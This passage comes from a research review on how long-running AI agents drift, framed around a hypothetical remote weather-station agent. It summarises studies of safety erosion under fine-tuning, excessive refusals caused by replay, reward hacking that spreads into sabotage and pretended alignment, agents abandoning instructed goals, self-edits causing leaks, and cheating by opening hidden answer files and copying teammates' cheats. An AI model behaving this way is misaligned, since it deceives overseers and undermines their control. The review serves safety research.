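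A long-lived agent would go through many rounds of training. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained models on programming, German summaries and science questions, one after another, in all six possible orders. The attack success rate ended above its starting level in every order, rising on average from 52.1 to 68.7 per cent for Mistral-7B and from 5.8 to 33.5 per cent for Llama-3-8B.

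The order of training had a large effect. Science questions raised Llama's rate to only 10.4 per cent when they came first, but the rate averaged 47.7 per cent when they came last. The damage didn't always accumulate, and in one sequence Mistral's rate fell from 72.9 to 57.9 per cent during the final task. Testing each type of training separately would therefore poorly predict the effect of a sequence. Repeating one type of training was enough to cause damage, since three rounds of programming alone raised the rate by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

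The erosion may partly be a return to earlier behaviour. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, compared models trained on different fifths of a general instruction dataset. The examples with the largest gradients did the most harm and left the models' outputs closer to those of the network before developers trained it to be helpful and safe. Many of these examples required a short answer where the model would normally write a long one. *SafeAnchor* (2026) cites evidence that the tendency to revert gets stronger as models grow, so larger models may not be safer from this kind of drift.

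A model that stops refusing may still recognise harmful requests. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), harmless training leaves the internal representation of safety in place but disrupts the late layers that turn it into a refusal. By analogy, the station's agent could still identify a fire correctly in a written test after losing the tendency to shut the valve.

### Replaying old examples

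The most effective protection in these studies was to keep practising the old behaviour. Alssum and colleagues stored 250 safety examples, equal to 5 per cent of the number of maths problems, along with the original model's raw output scores for them. Training the model to keep reproducing those scores cut the attack success rate after maths training from 66.0 to 0.5 per cent. The protected model scored 22.0 per cent on new maths problems, and the unprotected one scored 24.8 per cent.

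Replay still worked when the researchers mixed harmful examples into the maths data, as might happen if an agent trained on records of its own mistakes. With 20 per cent of the data harmful, the attack success rate was 3.5 per cent. Another method penalised changes in the network's internal response to the new data, without storing old examples. Its attack success rate was 2.7 per cent when 10 per cent of the data was harmful, but rose to 55.6 per cent when 20 per cent was harmful.

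Replay can also make a model refuse too much. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared two ways of using 500 stored examples, most of them harmful requests. One trained the model to give the stored answers, and the other trained it to match the original model's output scores. The table gives percentages averaged over three task orders. The harmless requests superficially resembled harmful ones.

| Training | Mistral: harmful requests carried out | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests carried out | Llama: harmless requests refused |
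|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new tasks | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| New tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Replay of stored answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Replay of original scores | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

A model that matches its original scores keeps its original faults as well as its strengths. Mistral carried out about half of the harmful requests before the new training and almost as many afterwards. Practising the stored answers made it much safer than the original, but it refused two-thirds of the harmless requests. Changing the mix of stored examples can shift this balance. In two task orders, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised the share of harmless examples from 30 to 50 per cent while using both kinds of replay. Refusals of harmless requests fell by 11 to 15 points, and the attack success rate rose by 1 to 6 points.

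Scores on the three new tasks were similar under all these methods. An owner who checked only the agent's daily work would not have noticed the lost refusals or the excessive ones.

Replay also requires somebody to know beforehand which behaviours need practice. Alssum and colleagues chose examples of the same safeguard they later tested. At the station, a stored set of fire drills would not help in a situation that nobody had thought to include.

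### Constraining the updates

Some methods limit how the weights can move instead of replaying old examples. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty of (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)² for each weight, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and Fᵢ is the weight's estimated importance to the old behaviour. The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value, θᵢ,old, as a substitute for the pull that practising the old behaviour would provide. But EWC treats each weight separately, so it can miss damage from changes to weights that matter in combination.

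In Alssum and colleagues' tests, EWC reduced the attack success rate after maths training only from 66.0 to 44.8 per cent. After programming training, the rate with EWC was 8.7 per cent, but the model's programming score fell from 20.7 to 8.5 per cent because EWC had also blocked much of the new learning.

Bach and colleagues tested constraints over a longer sequence of general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over all four stages. In an earlier test, the starting rates were about 2 per cent for Qwen2.5 and 3 per cent for Llama 3.1.

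| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Penalty for departing from the original outputs | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| Separate directions for each task's updates | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Random selection of training examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Examples with moderate gradients only | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

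The results varied widely between stages, so small differences in the table mean little. Choosing examples with moderate gradients gave the lowest average for every model, much lower than choosing examples at random. It also needs no stored safety data, so an isolated agent could do it alone. However, a large gradient means an example differs greatly from what the network would have produced. The station's first hard frost might be such an example, and the agent would then skip the records it most needed to learn from.

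Das and colleagues had more success with a constraint that limits weight changes in safety-sensitive directions and discourages overlap between safety updates and task updates. It reduced the loss of safe behaviour by up to 50 per cent without lowering performance on the new tasks. Springer and colleagues' theory suggests that the sensitive directions can rotate as the weights change, which would be a weakness for methods that identify them only once. An agent running for ten years would probably have to identify them again, which would require examples of the old behaviour.

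Bach and colleagues also describe why small losses may give little warning of larger ones. A safe model's weights lie in a region called a safety basin, and safety collapses abruptly at its edge. Training on large-gradient examples narrowed this region, so a smaller change in the weights could then push the model out.

### Rewards that teach general misconduct

A network forgets an old behaviour because training does nothing to preserve it. Training can also reward the wrong behaviour, and the effects may spread well beyond the task. Springer and colleagues found that training small models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice made them about as harmful on unrelated requests as training on openly harmful examples did.

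Anthropic researchers studied a more natural route to misalignment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early so that the tests appeared to pass. They then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they allowed such cheating.

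The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, its behaviour also got worse in ways nobody had trained it to behave, on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with fictional criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it also tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts.

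Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversations that resembled that training, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent. A test that used only conversations would have missed the remaining misbehaviour.

When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. This suggests that the model had generalised from breaking a rule, and not simply from the actions that earned the reward. The experiment shows that learning to cheat can change a model's general dispositions, but it doesn't show how often this would happen, because the researchers supplied the cheating methods and selected tasks that were vulnerable to them.

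The station's agent could encounter a similar flaw in its reward even if nobody planted one. If the reward depended on a complete set of daily readings, the agent could earn all of it by inventing the missing ones. Anthropic's researchers noticed the cheating and changed the training. With no human contact, the station's agent would keep training on the same reward for years, and a habit of falsifying readings might spread to its maintenance reports.

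### Chosen tasks and maintained rewards

In all these experiments, researchers decided what the network would learn and kept the source of feedback working. Dohare and colleagues chose which images to pair, used labels that people had already checked, and reset the network's output connections each time the ImageNet task changed. Abbas and colleagues used game software that counted points the same way on the fiftieth day as on the first.

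A remote agent would depend on feedback that can become less accurate over time. Suppose a weather station's network learns to predict the readings from a rain gauge, and the gauge slowly clogs with dust. The network will learn to predict the faulty readings, and its loss may stay low because its predictions still match them. Replaying old readings during training would help only if the agent could identify them as more accurate than the new ones.

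The agent's own choices would also shape its training data. If it stopped visiting a pump, it would collect no more examples of pump faults and could get worse at recognising them. An agent that sets its own exercises can stop practising a skill without recording any decision to drop it.

Laboratory conditions are harsher than the station's in other ways. Researchers often choose unrelated tasks to make forgetting easy to see, and they compress a lot of learning into hours or days. A cautious designer could train the station's agent rarely, with small steps and plenty of old examples. The experiments on the erosion of refusals also used models with no more than 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. For these reasons, the percentages from those experiments can't be converted into an annual rate of drift for a deployed agent.

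## Experiments on the goals and conduct of language-model agents

The weather station's agent would have standing instructions to follow for ten years, unlike most of the networks in the retraining experiments. Researchers have tested agents with fixed weights by pressuring them to abandon a goal. They have also let agents rewrite parts of themselves and checked how the agents then behaved.

### A fund manager under pressure

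Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had language models manage an imaginary investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Every simulated quarter, the agent received new prices and a new budget, then bought and sold shares. Each share suited only one of the two goals, so the agent's trades revealed which goal it was following.

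In one test, the agent received messages for 30 quarters that pushed it towards the other goal without ever telling it to change its goal. Investors complained by email, news articles praised rival funds, and colleagues asked distracting technical questions. If the agent gave in, later articles praised its new strategy.

Another test required the agent to switch goals by itself. Its instructions were to pursue profit first, as a means to an end, and to go back to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The profit phase lasted 2 to 64 quarters, or about 3,000 to 91,000 tokens, and Arike and colleagues then scored the next 10 quarters. In some runs they also added the pressure messages.

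Each agent received separate scores for wrong actions and for failures to act. The score for wrong actions compares a test run with an undisturbed run of the same model. An agent that puts 80 per cent of its available money into the right shares when undisturbed and 60 per cent in the test scores 0.2. The score for failing to act is the proportion of the final portfolio still in the wrong shares, minus the same figure for the undisturbed run. Suppose an agent spends all its new money correctly but never sells the polluting shares it bought earlier. If those make up 70 per cent of its portfolio and an undisturbed agent would hold none, it scores 0 for wrong actions and 0.7 for failing to act.

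Neither score can fall below zero, so ordinary variation raises the averages. If a faithful agent's runs landed 0.1 above or below the baseline equally often, its average score would be 0.05. Small scores are therefore weak evidence of drift.

With a plain statement of the goal, the four models under pressure had drift scores for wrong actions between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a few sentences that described the assigned goal as the agent's "one and only goal" removed nearly all of the drift in the tests that used pressure alone.

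The stronger wording was not enough to prevent drift when agents had to change course. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs. But after the longest profit phase, with pressure messages added, it scored 0.72 for failing to act, because it kept shares it should have sold. It also never misstated its goal when Arike and colleagues asked for it at the end of each run, so neither its purchases nor its own account would have revealed the problem.

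To find the cause of the drift, the researchers changed what the agent had in its context when the profit phase ended. Replacing that phase with one repeated token, so that the instructions were just as far back, removed most of the drift. When they cleared the context but kept the portfolio, longer profit phases no longer caused more drift. Filling the context with examples of the agent replying in nonsense brought drift back, and more examples produced more drift, although most of the correlations with the original results were not statistically significant. The most likely explanation is that the agent was continuing the pattern of its past behaviour in the context.

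The station's agent starts each day with an empty context, which removes this cause of drift unless its notes recreate the pattern. A log with 200 entries reading "Cleared alarm, carried on" might recreate it.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

*Inherited Goal Drift* repeats the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted during 30 quarters of pressure.

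The experimenters then gave newer models the full transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and asked each to continue it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini had also been through a 32-quarter first phase with a different goal. There, only GPT-5.1 reliably got back to zero drift within 10 quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old shares, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done.

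How reliably a model followed instructions did not predict how well it resisted inheriting drift. In tests where a user message contradicted the system instruction, Qwen3-235B followed the system instruction more often than most models, but it was among the models most prone to inherit drift.

An agent's record of past behaviour can also outweigh corrected instructions, much as old memories did in Tallam's trial. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and the experimenters then edited its original instructions to say that the goal was low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models switched.

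How much drift a model inherits depends on the task. In a second simulation, the agent ordered the queue in an emergency room. It was instructed to put insured patients first, while messages and deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models returned to the instructed order after taking over a queue that departed from it, perhaps because sorting a list is less confusing than running a portfolio. The scores measure departure from instructions, not bad conduct, and many people would prefer the "drifted" queue because it treats the sickest first.

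### Instructions that conflict with trained values

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming requests in a row and a rule to follow throughout. Comments in the code contained arguments against the rule, in tones ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a legal notice. They also tested the opposite of each rule, with comments against that instead. For example, some agents had to save time by reusing an earlier login check, despite comments in favour of checking again, while others had to check every time, despite comments in favour of speed.

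The agents gave up some rules much more readily than their opposites. By the ninth request, every run of GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule about reusing login checks, but it rarely broke the opposite rule. Once the comments appealed to privacy, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped obeying an instruction to export user records with names attached, but they almost never broke an instruction to remove the names. Grok Code Fast 1 leaned the other way and exported identifiable records against its instructions.

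The likely reason is that training had already given the models a preference for security or privacy, and the comments gave them grounds to act on it. Without comments, violations were rarer, and some may have been simple mistakes. The comments also accumulated as the work went on, so the experiment can't separate the effect of time from the effect of repeated argument. The experiment covered three models, with ten runs for each combination of rule and pressure.

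At the station, the instructions most at risk would be those that go against the agent's trained caution. The owner might want readings to continue through storms, even if this puts some strain on the engine. Ten winters of log entries about engine strain would push the agent away from that instruction as steadily as the comments did, and nobody would be there to repeat the instruction and explain the reasons for it.

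### Losing an intention or its object

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, distinguishes two kinds of drift that could make an agent stop checking the oil: commitment drift, in which it loses the intention to check, and binding drift, in which it keeps the intention but loses its object, for example by reading the coolant gauge by mistake.

Commitment drift and binding drift need different repairs. For commitment drift, Arjmandi stores the plan outside the model, and the part of the agent that chooses actions reads it at each turn. For binding drift, his software shows each goal next to a tested description of the thing it concerns. He built an agent with both repairs and had it play games from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players must work out the rules by acting. He then removed one repair at a time.

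Removing the stored plan raised the share of scored steps on which the agent departed from that plan from zero to 100 per cent. The rate at which it acted on the wrong object stayed at zero. Removing the binding repair changed neither rate, because ordinary code was already checking which object each action had hit.

The jump from zero to 100 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the agent was measured against a plan it could not see. After removing the stored plan, the software kept working out what the plan would have been and counted every departure from it. The figure also comes from two usable runs of one game, and the agent did not complete a level in any of 52 runs. The distinction is still useful, because a designer who knows that binding errors are likely can have simple code confirm which gauge the agent is reading.

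Summarising can also remove an intention, as it removed the database rule in the AgingBench example. According to *Governance Decay* (2026), the rules most at risk are those specific to one job, which standard safety tests rarely cover. *Governance Decay* proposes keeping such rules word for word, outside the text that the software summarises. This would protect a written rule such as "Check the oil before silencing the alarm", but not an understanding that nobody wrote down as a rule.

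### Agents that rewrite themselves

In all these tests, the pressure came from outside and the agent itself stayed the same. Shao and colleagues studied agents that change as they work, and looked separately at their weights, memory, tools and workflow.

To study the effect of changes in weights, researchers trained two small models for 200 steps on coding problems that the models had set themselves, testing them every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually throughout. The problems contained nothing openly harmful, so the decline resembles the loss of safety that ordinary further training causes.

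Memory produced a more abrupt change in one simulation, in which a customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests and stored a record of them. The agent behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs show that the trigger came between rounds 50 and 60, when the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. Each checkpoint used only ten questions, so the exact shape of the fall is uncertain.

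Shao and colleagues also wrote memories in which a shortcut had usually earned good feedback, and tested seven leading models with them. In a medical example, past patients had responded well to reassurance, and the agent advised a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The models acted against the interests of the user or the firm in about 72 per cent of cases on average with these memories, and in none without them. Memory alone can therefore cause the failure, but the experiment didn't measure how often an agent would collect such misleading memories by itself.

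The tests on tools did not compare the agent with an earlier version of itself, so they measure carelessness more than drift. In 25 pairs of tasks, the agent could first make a tool and then faced a similar task with a security risk. The second task ended unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time on average across eight models, and 76 per cent for the worst, GPT-4o. When agents looked at popular software projects into which the researchers had inserted malicious code, even the most cautious model refused only 7 per cent of them.

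Shao and colleagues used software to search for the workflow, or sequence of steps for producing an answer, that scored best on programming problems. The winning workflow generated three answers and picked one. When the request was for a malicious program, it tended to pick the most detailed answer, which was often the most damaging.

The table gives the results in per cent, including what happened when the researchers tried a simple remedy.

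| What changed and what was measured | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: coding agent refuses harmful requests | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory: coding agent carries out harmful requests | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Memory: agents take harmful shortcuts | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |
| Workflow: agent refuses harmful requests | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow: agent carries out harmful requests | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

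Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules helped with the memory problem, and telling it to consider safety when picking an answer helped with the workflow problem. Neither instruction restored the original behaviour. Extra safety training after self-training raised one model's safety score only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its score before self-training. The largest improvement came from telling agents to judge whether a software project was safe before adopting it, which raised one model's refusals of malicious code from 7 to 69 per cent.

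These remedies require few resources, and a designer could build them all into the station's agent before leaving. But each one addresses a fault that the researchers had already found.

### Tracing a failure to a self-edit

An agent's score can fall after the agent changes even if the change wasn't responsible, because agents behave differently from run to run. To account for this, *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) runs two copies of each agent, one that can edit itself and one that can't.

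The agents work as personal assistants to a fictional user, with 89 files covering the user's email, health, money and travel. In each of 48 sequences, an agent first does five ordinary tasks, and feedback encourages it to be quicker or more thorough. The self-editing copy may revise one part of its harness, either its controller files (standing instructions and procedures), its memory or its tools. The researchers then stop the edits and give both copies five new tasks that test safety. Each of these tasks can be completed safely.

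A failure counts as the result of self-editing only if the self-editing copy fails, the other copy stays safe, and a language model acting as judge connects the failure to an earlier edit. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. The tool worked well for the task that prompted it but later leaked information.

Across three recent models, the self-editing agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, or 44 per cent, and the unedited copies failed none. They also completed more of the tasks, 47 per cent compared with 36. Edits to tools led to failures in 56 per cent of tests, edits to controller files in 39 per cent and edits to memory in 37 per cent.

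The contrast between 316 and zero greatly exaggerates the effect because of how the researchers chose the tests. They kept tests that the unedited copy passed, then reworded them up to five times to find versions that the self-editing copy would fail. This is a reasonable way to find out whether such failures exist, but it reveals little about how common they are. The results from all the versions they tried are a better guide. Over 3,435 attempts each, self-editing agents failed 32 per cent of the time and unedited ones 24 per cent. Even that gap of 8 percentage points may be too large, because the researchers were rewording the tests to make the self-editing copy fail.

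Chance also had a large effect on which copy in a pair failed. Only the self-editing copy failed in 514 pairs, and only the unedited copy failed in 242. Someone who saw only a handful of pairs could easily have concluded that self-editing made agents safer.

Das and colleagues note that their method measures the effect of the whole history of edits and can't isolate the effect of one edit, which would take a third copy that differed from the self-editing agent in only that edit. Their longest history also covered only five tasks. The agent at the station might make thousands of edits to all three parts of its harness, and edits to one part could change how it uses another.

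The agents' written reasoning gave some warning. In one model, Kimi K2.5, self-editing raised the share of risks that the agent noticed or introduced but left unresolved from 28 to 47 per cent. An automatic monitor that read this reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. The monitor did worst on tools, where the agent's reasoning can look harmless because the fault lies inside the tool.

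### Cheating that returns

An agent can also discover a shortcut by accident and then keep using it. To study this, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, built Hack-Verifiable TextArena by adding an imitation file system to a collection of text games. Players can access the file system, which contains forbidden advantages such as a hidden file with the answer. The software records whether the agent opens that file, so researchers can check directly whether it cheated.

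In the experiment on memory, agents played ten games of Wordle in a row, guessing a five-letter word each time, and remembered all the earlier games. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated, though they often played several games before they found the hidden file. Once an agent had cheated, it almost always cheated again. The other two models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never cheated in this test, although both did in others.

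The cheating that Roth and colleagues call "addictive" can be explained more simply. An agent that knows where the answer is can get it again with no effort, and every game offered the same opportunity to cheat. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes persistence, where an earlier change keeps affecting an agent, from repeated exposure to the same cause. To separate the two here, researchers would need to move the agent to a new game with a different shortcut, or erase its memory of the file and see whether it looked again.

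How long an unattended agent runs before it first misbehaves may matter more than why it does so. Some agents that cheated in nearly every later game would have passed a trial of one or two games. The station's agent runs for 3,650 days, so a short trial could miss misbehaviour that begins only after the agent notices that nobody checks the rainfall figures.

Other experiments in the same collection suggest when an agent might start cheating. Most models cheated more as the games got harder. Threats and promises of reward made little difference. An explicit ban reduced cheating in every model but did not end it. Taking honest readings at the station would get harder each year as its instruments wore out, while inventing them would stay easy.

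### Cheating that spreads

Cheating can also pass from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, all with fixed weights. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass it and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish properly.

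Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work, in which software marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

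Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

GPT-5.6 Luna's high starting rate of cheating came from a single sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The sentence was true and did not give permission to cheat. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read it, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members that had an empty record and did not see the sentence.

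Cheats still influenced other agents after being rejected. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one also cheated. A note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. A warning in the team's chat worked much better, but only if it came before the system had accepted a cheat.

The station has only one agent, so the most relevant result is about agents repeating their own past behaviour. When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with 84 of 84 when the same code came from a teammate. The station's log would contain the same kind of example if its agent once filled a gap with an invented temperature and the harness logged the day as complete.

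Vaid also tested whether the habit carries over to a new problem. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen nothing. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The general habit mostly disappeared after the kind of handover that the station's agent goes through every night. A specific example kept in a record that the agent consults is therefore a greater danger than the general habit.

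In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. But on another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

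The ranking of models may also depend on the setting. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained agents until they cheated and found that even small ones could pass the habit to stronger models. According to Vaid, their tests showed Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, roughly the reverse of what he found in his own experiments. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that models which began well behaved moved quickly towards misconduct, whether by repeating their own rewarded misconduct or by imitating each other.

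### From hours to years

Most of these experiments were designed to produce drift. Arike and colleagues sent a stream of persuasive messages, Saebo and colleagues planted comments, and Vaid used problems that a program could pass only by cheating. Such experiments are a good way to find weaknesses, but their results can't be used to estimate the rate of drift in ordinary work.

Agents seem to keep to their goals better in longer runs without such pressure. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built computer games from an empty folder, typically over 2.6 to 7.9 hours. According to the development logs, they rarely lost track of the goal, even though the best set-up met less than two-thirds of the requirements. The longest run used 14,407 calls to the model and 2.13 billion tokens, or about 148,000 tokens per call. Most of those tokens were probably the same material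 read again, so the run contained far less new experience than the total suggests. The agents also had a detailed specification and could test the game as they went, which gave them an outside check that a rainfall record lacks.

Extrapolating a rate of change from a few hours to ten years requires an assumption about how the change proceeds over time, and the experiments found several patterns. Safety fell gradually in Shao and colleagues' self-training models and suddenly in their customer-service agent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a third pattern in Vending-Bench, the simulated vending-machine business. In runs of more than 20 million tokens, capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. The collapses were not clearly connected to the context filling up.

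Drift can also level off. Suppose an agent invents readings with probability p on the day after it has done so, and with probability q on any other day. In the long run, as many days must begin a spell of cheating as end one, so the share of days with invented readings settles at

q ÷ (1 − p + q)

Vaid's figures for handover by notes, 39 and 32 per cent, can serve as rough stand-ins for p and q. The share then settles within a few days at about 34 per cent, hardly more than if the notes had no effect. With his figures for a continuing conversation, 70 and 32 per cent, it would be 52 per cent. In both cases, the share would be no higher in the tenth year than in the first month.

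A rare change matters much more if it is hard to reverse, as with the qualifications in the notes file. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of picking up a bad habit and never loses it, the chance that it will have the habit after ten years is 97 per cent. If it also has a 1 in 100 chance each day of dropping the habit, it will have it only about 9 per cent of the time. A week-long test would probably detect nothing in either case. Experiments so far have concentrated on how agents go wrong, and few have measured how often they return to good conduct without help.

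## Records of spacecraft and agents left running

The experiments on language-model agents lasted hours or days, but spacecraft have worked far from people for decades. Voyager 1 left Earth in 1977 and was still sending data in 2024. But spacecraft software learns very little, and engineers on Earth have rescued several craft that could not have recovered alone. Spacecraft records are therefore more useful for showing how isolated machines fail than for predicting how a learning agent would change.

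### Faults on 18 missions

*An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software* (Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi, 2010) classifies the faults found in the on-board software of 18 missions run by NASA and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). A "Bohrbug" causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur, so testing usually finds it. A "Mandelbug" has causes so complex that its failures look random. For example, two parts of a program may clash only when they run in a particular order, so retrying the operation may work. Aging-related bugs, such as the Patriot's clock error, are Mandelbugs whose effects build up as a program runs.

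*Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (Weiss, Gautham and colleagues, 2021) reports that 61.4 per cent of 520 faults were Bohrbugs and 36.5 per cent were Mandelbugs. It also reports that 4.4 per cent were aging-related bugs, but it is unclear whether this is a share of all the faults (about 23) or only of the Mandelbugs (about 8).

Either way, planned restarts could have prevented only a small share of these faults, which limits what a restart schedule like the one Tai and colleagues calculated for deep-space missions could achieve. But a single aging-related bug can end a mission, so the number of faults is not a measure of the danger.

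A learning agent could also have faults that build up over time, like an aging-related bug, and then recur reliably, like a Bohrbug. The weather station's note "Ignore low-oil alarm" took 2,000 sessions to form but would then cause the same mistake at every alarm.

In a later study, *The nature of the times to flight software failure during space missions*, Alonso, Grottke and colleagues (2012) examined when software failed on eight missions, first testing for a trend in the gaps between failures. If a craft's software fails after 2, 5, 11 and 23 months, the gaps are growing and the software is becoming more reliable, whereas shrinking gaps would mean it is becoming less reliable. The study covered only Bohrbugs and Mandelbugs unrelated to aging, so it can't show whether aging-related failures became more frequent. Even a clear trend would be hard to interpret, because engineers correct faults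 during a mission and a craft does far more during a flyby than while coasting.

A wider review also found that restarts would rarely have helped. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop analysed 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023, 39 of them involving spacecraft or launch vehicles. The software kept running but produced wrong output in 47 incidents, and it stopped or stalled in the other 8. Prokop judged that a reboot would have cleared only three of the stoppages and the Patriot's clock error.

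That figure probably understates the value of rebooting. Prokop included only incidents that caused a loss, a delay or a close call, so the list leaves out faults that a reboot fixed without such consequences. The 47 cases of wrong output are still a concern for anyone designing an unattended system. A watchdog timer reboots a computer that stops responding, so it would not react to an agent that ignored the oil alarm but otherwise kept to its schedule.

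Six of the 55 incidents began with a bad command or other operator error. One such command ended the Viking 1 mission in 1982, another destroyed the Soviet probe Phobos 1 in 1988, and a third cut off contact with Voyager 2 for a time in 2023. An agent that nobody can contact would at least avoid errors of this kind.

### Waiting for orders

Spacecraft usually respond to unfamiliar problems by stopping and waiting for help. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, give the examples of a probe that enters safe mode when its navigation fails and a Mars rover that halts at an unexpected obstacle. A craft in safe mode suspends its scientific work, protects its power supply and communications, and waits for instructions from Earth.

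A spacecraft can't follow instructions it doesn't receive, so designers often add a command-loss timer that resets each time a command arrives. If the timer runs out, the craft's own radio may have failed, so the craft works through a stored list of remedies, such as switching to a spare receiver.

Both mechanisms depend on somebody trying to get in touch. At the weather station, safe mode would stop the measurements permanently, because no visitor is coming to restart them. A command-loss timer would run out even if nothing was wrong, and the agent would start switching between working radios. A designer could replace the wait for orders with a minimal routine, such as keeping the batteries charged and recording only the temperature. But the designer would also have to specify in advance the condition for returning to normal work, and a drifting agent might misjudge whether it had met that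 condition.

### A stuck bit on Voyager 1

In November 2023, JPL announced that Voyager 1 had stopped sending readable data. According to Aerospace America, the cause was a stuck bit in a memory chip of the Flight Data Subsystem, one of the craft's three computers.

A computer can repair a flipped bit by writing the correct value back, but it can't change a stuck bit, so the damaged memory remains unusable. JPL's engineers divided the affected code into sections, moved these to different parts of Voyager 1's computer memory and adjusted them to work together. The spacecraft began sending usable data again in April 2024, two days after JPL sent the fix.

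Finding the fault took months, partly because almost all the engineers and programmers who built Voyager had retired or died. The team had to work out from old documents why their predecessors had written the code as they did.

A capable agent might be able to make such a repair alone, but it would have to rewrite software it depended on, with nobody to check the result. *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (2026) describes software updates on satellites in orbit as high-risk even for human teams. An owner could avoid that risk by forbidding the station's agent to change its own software, but over ten years the ban might leave the agent unable to work around a failed chip.

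### The loss of Deep Impact

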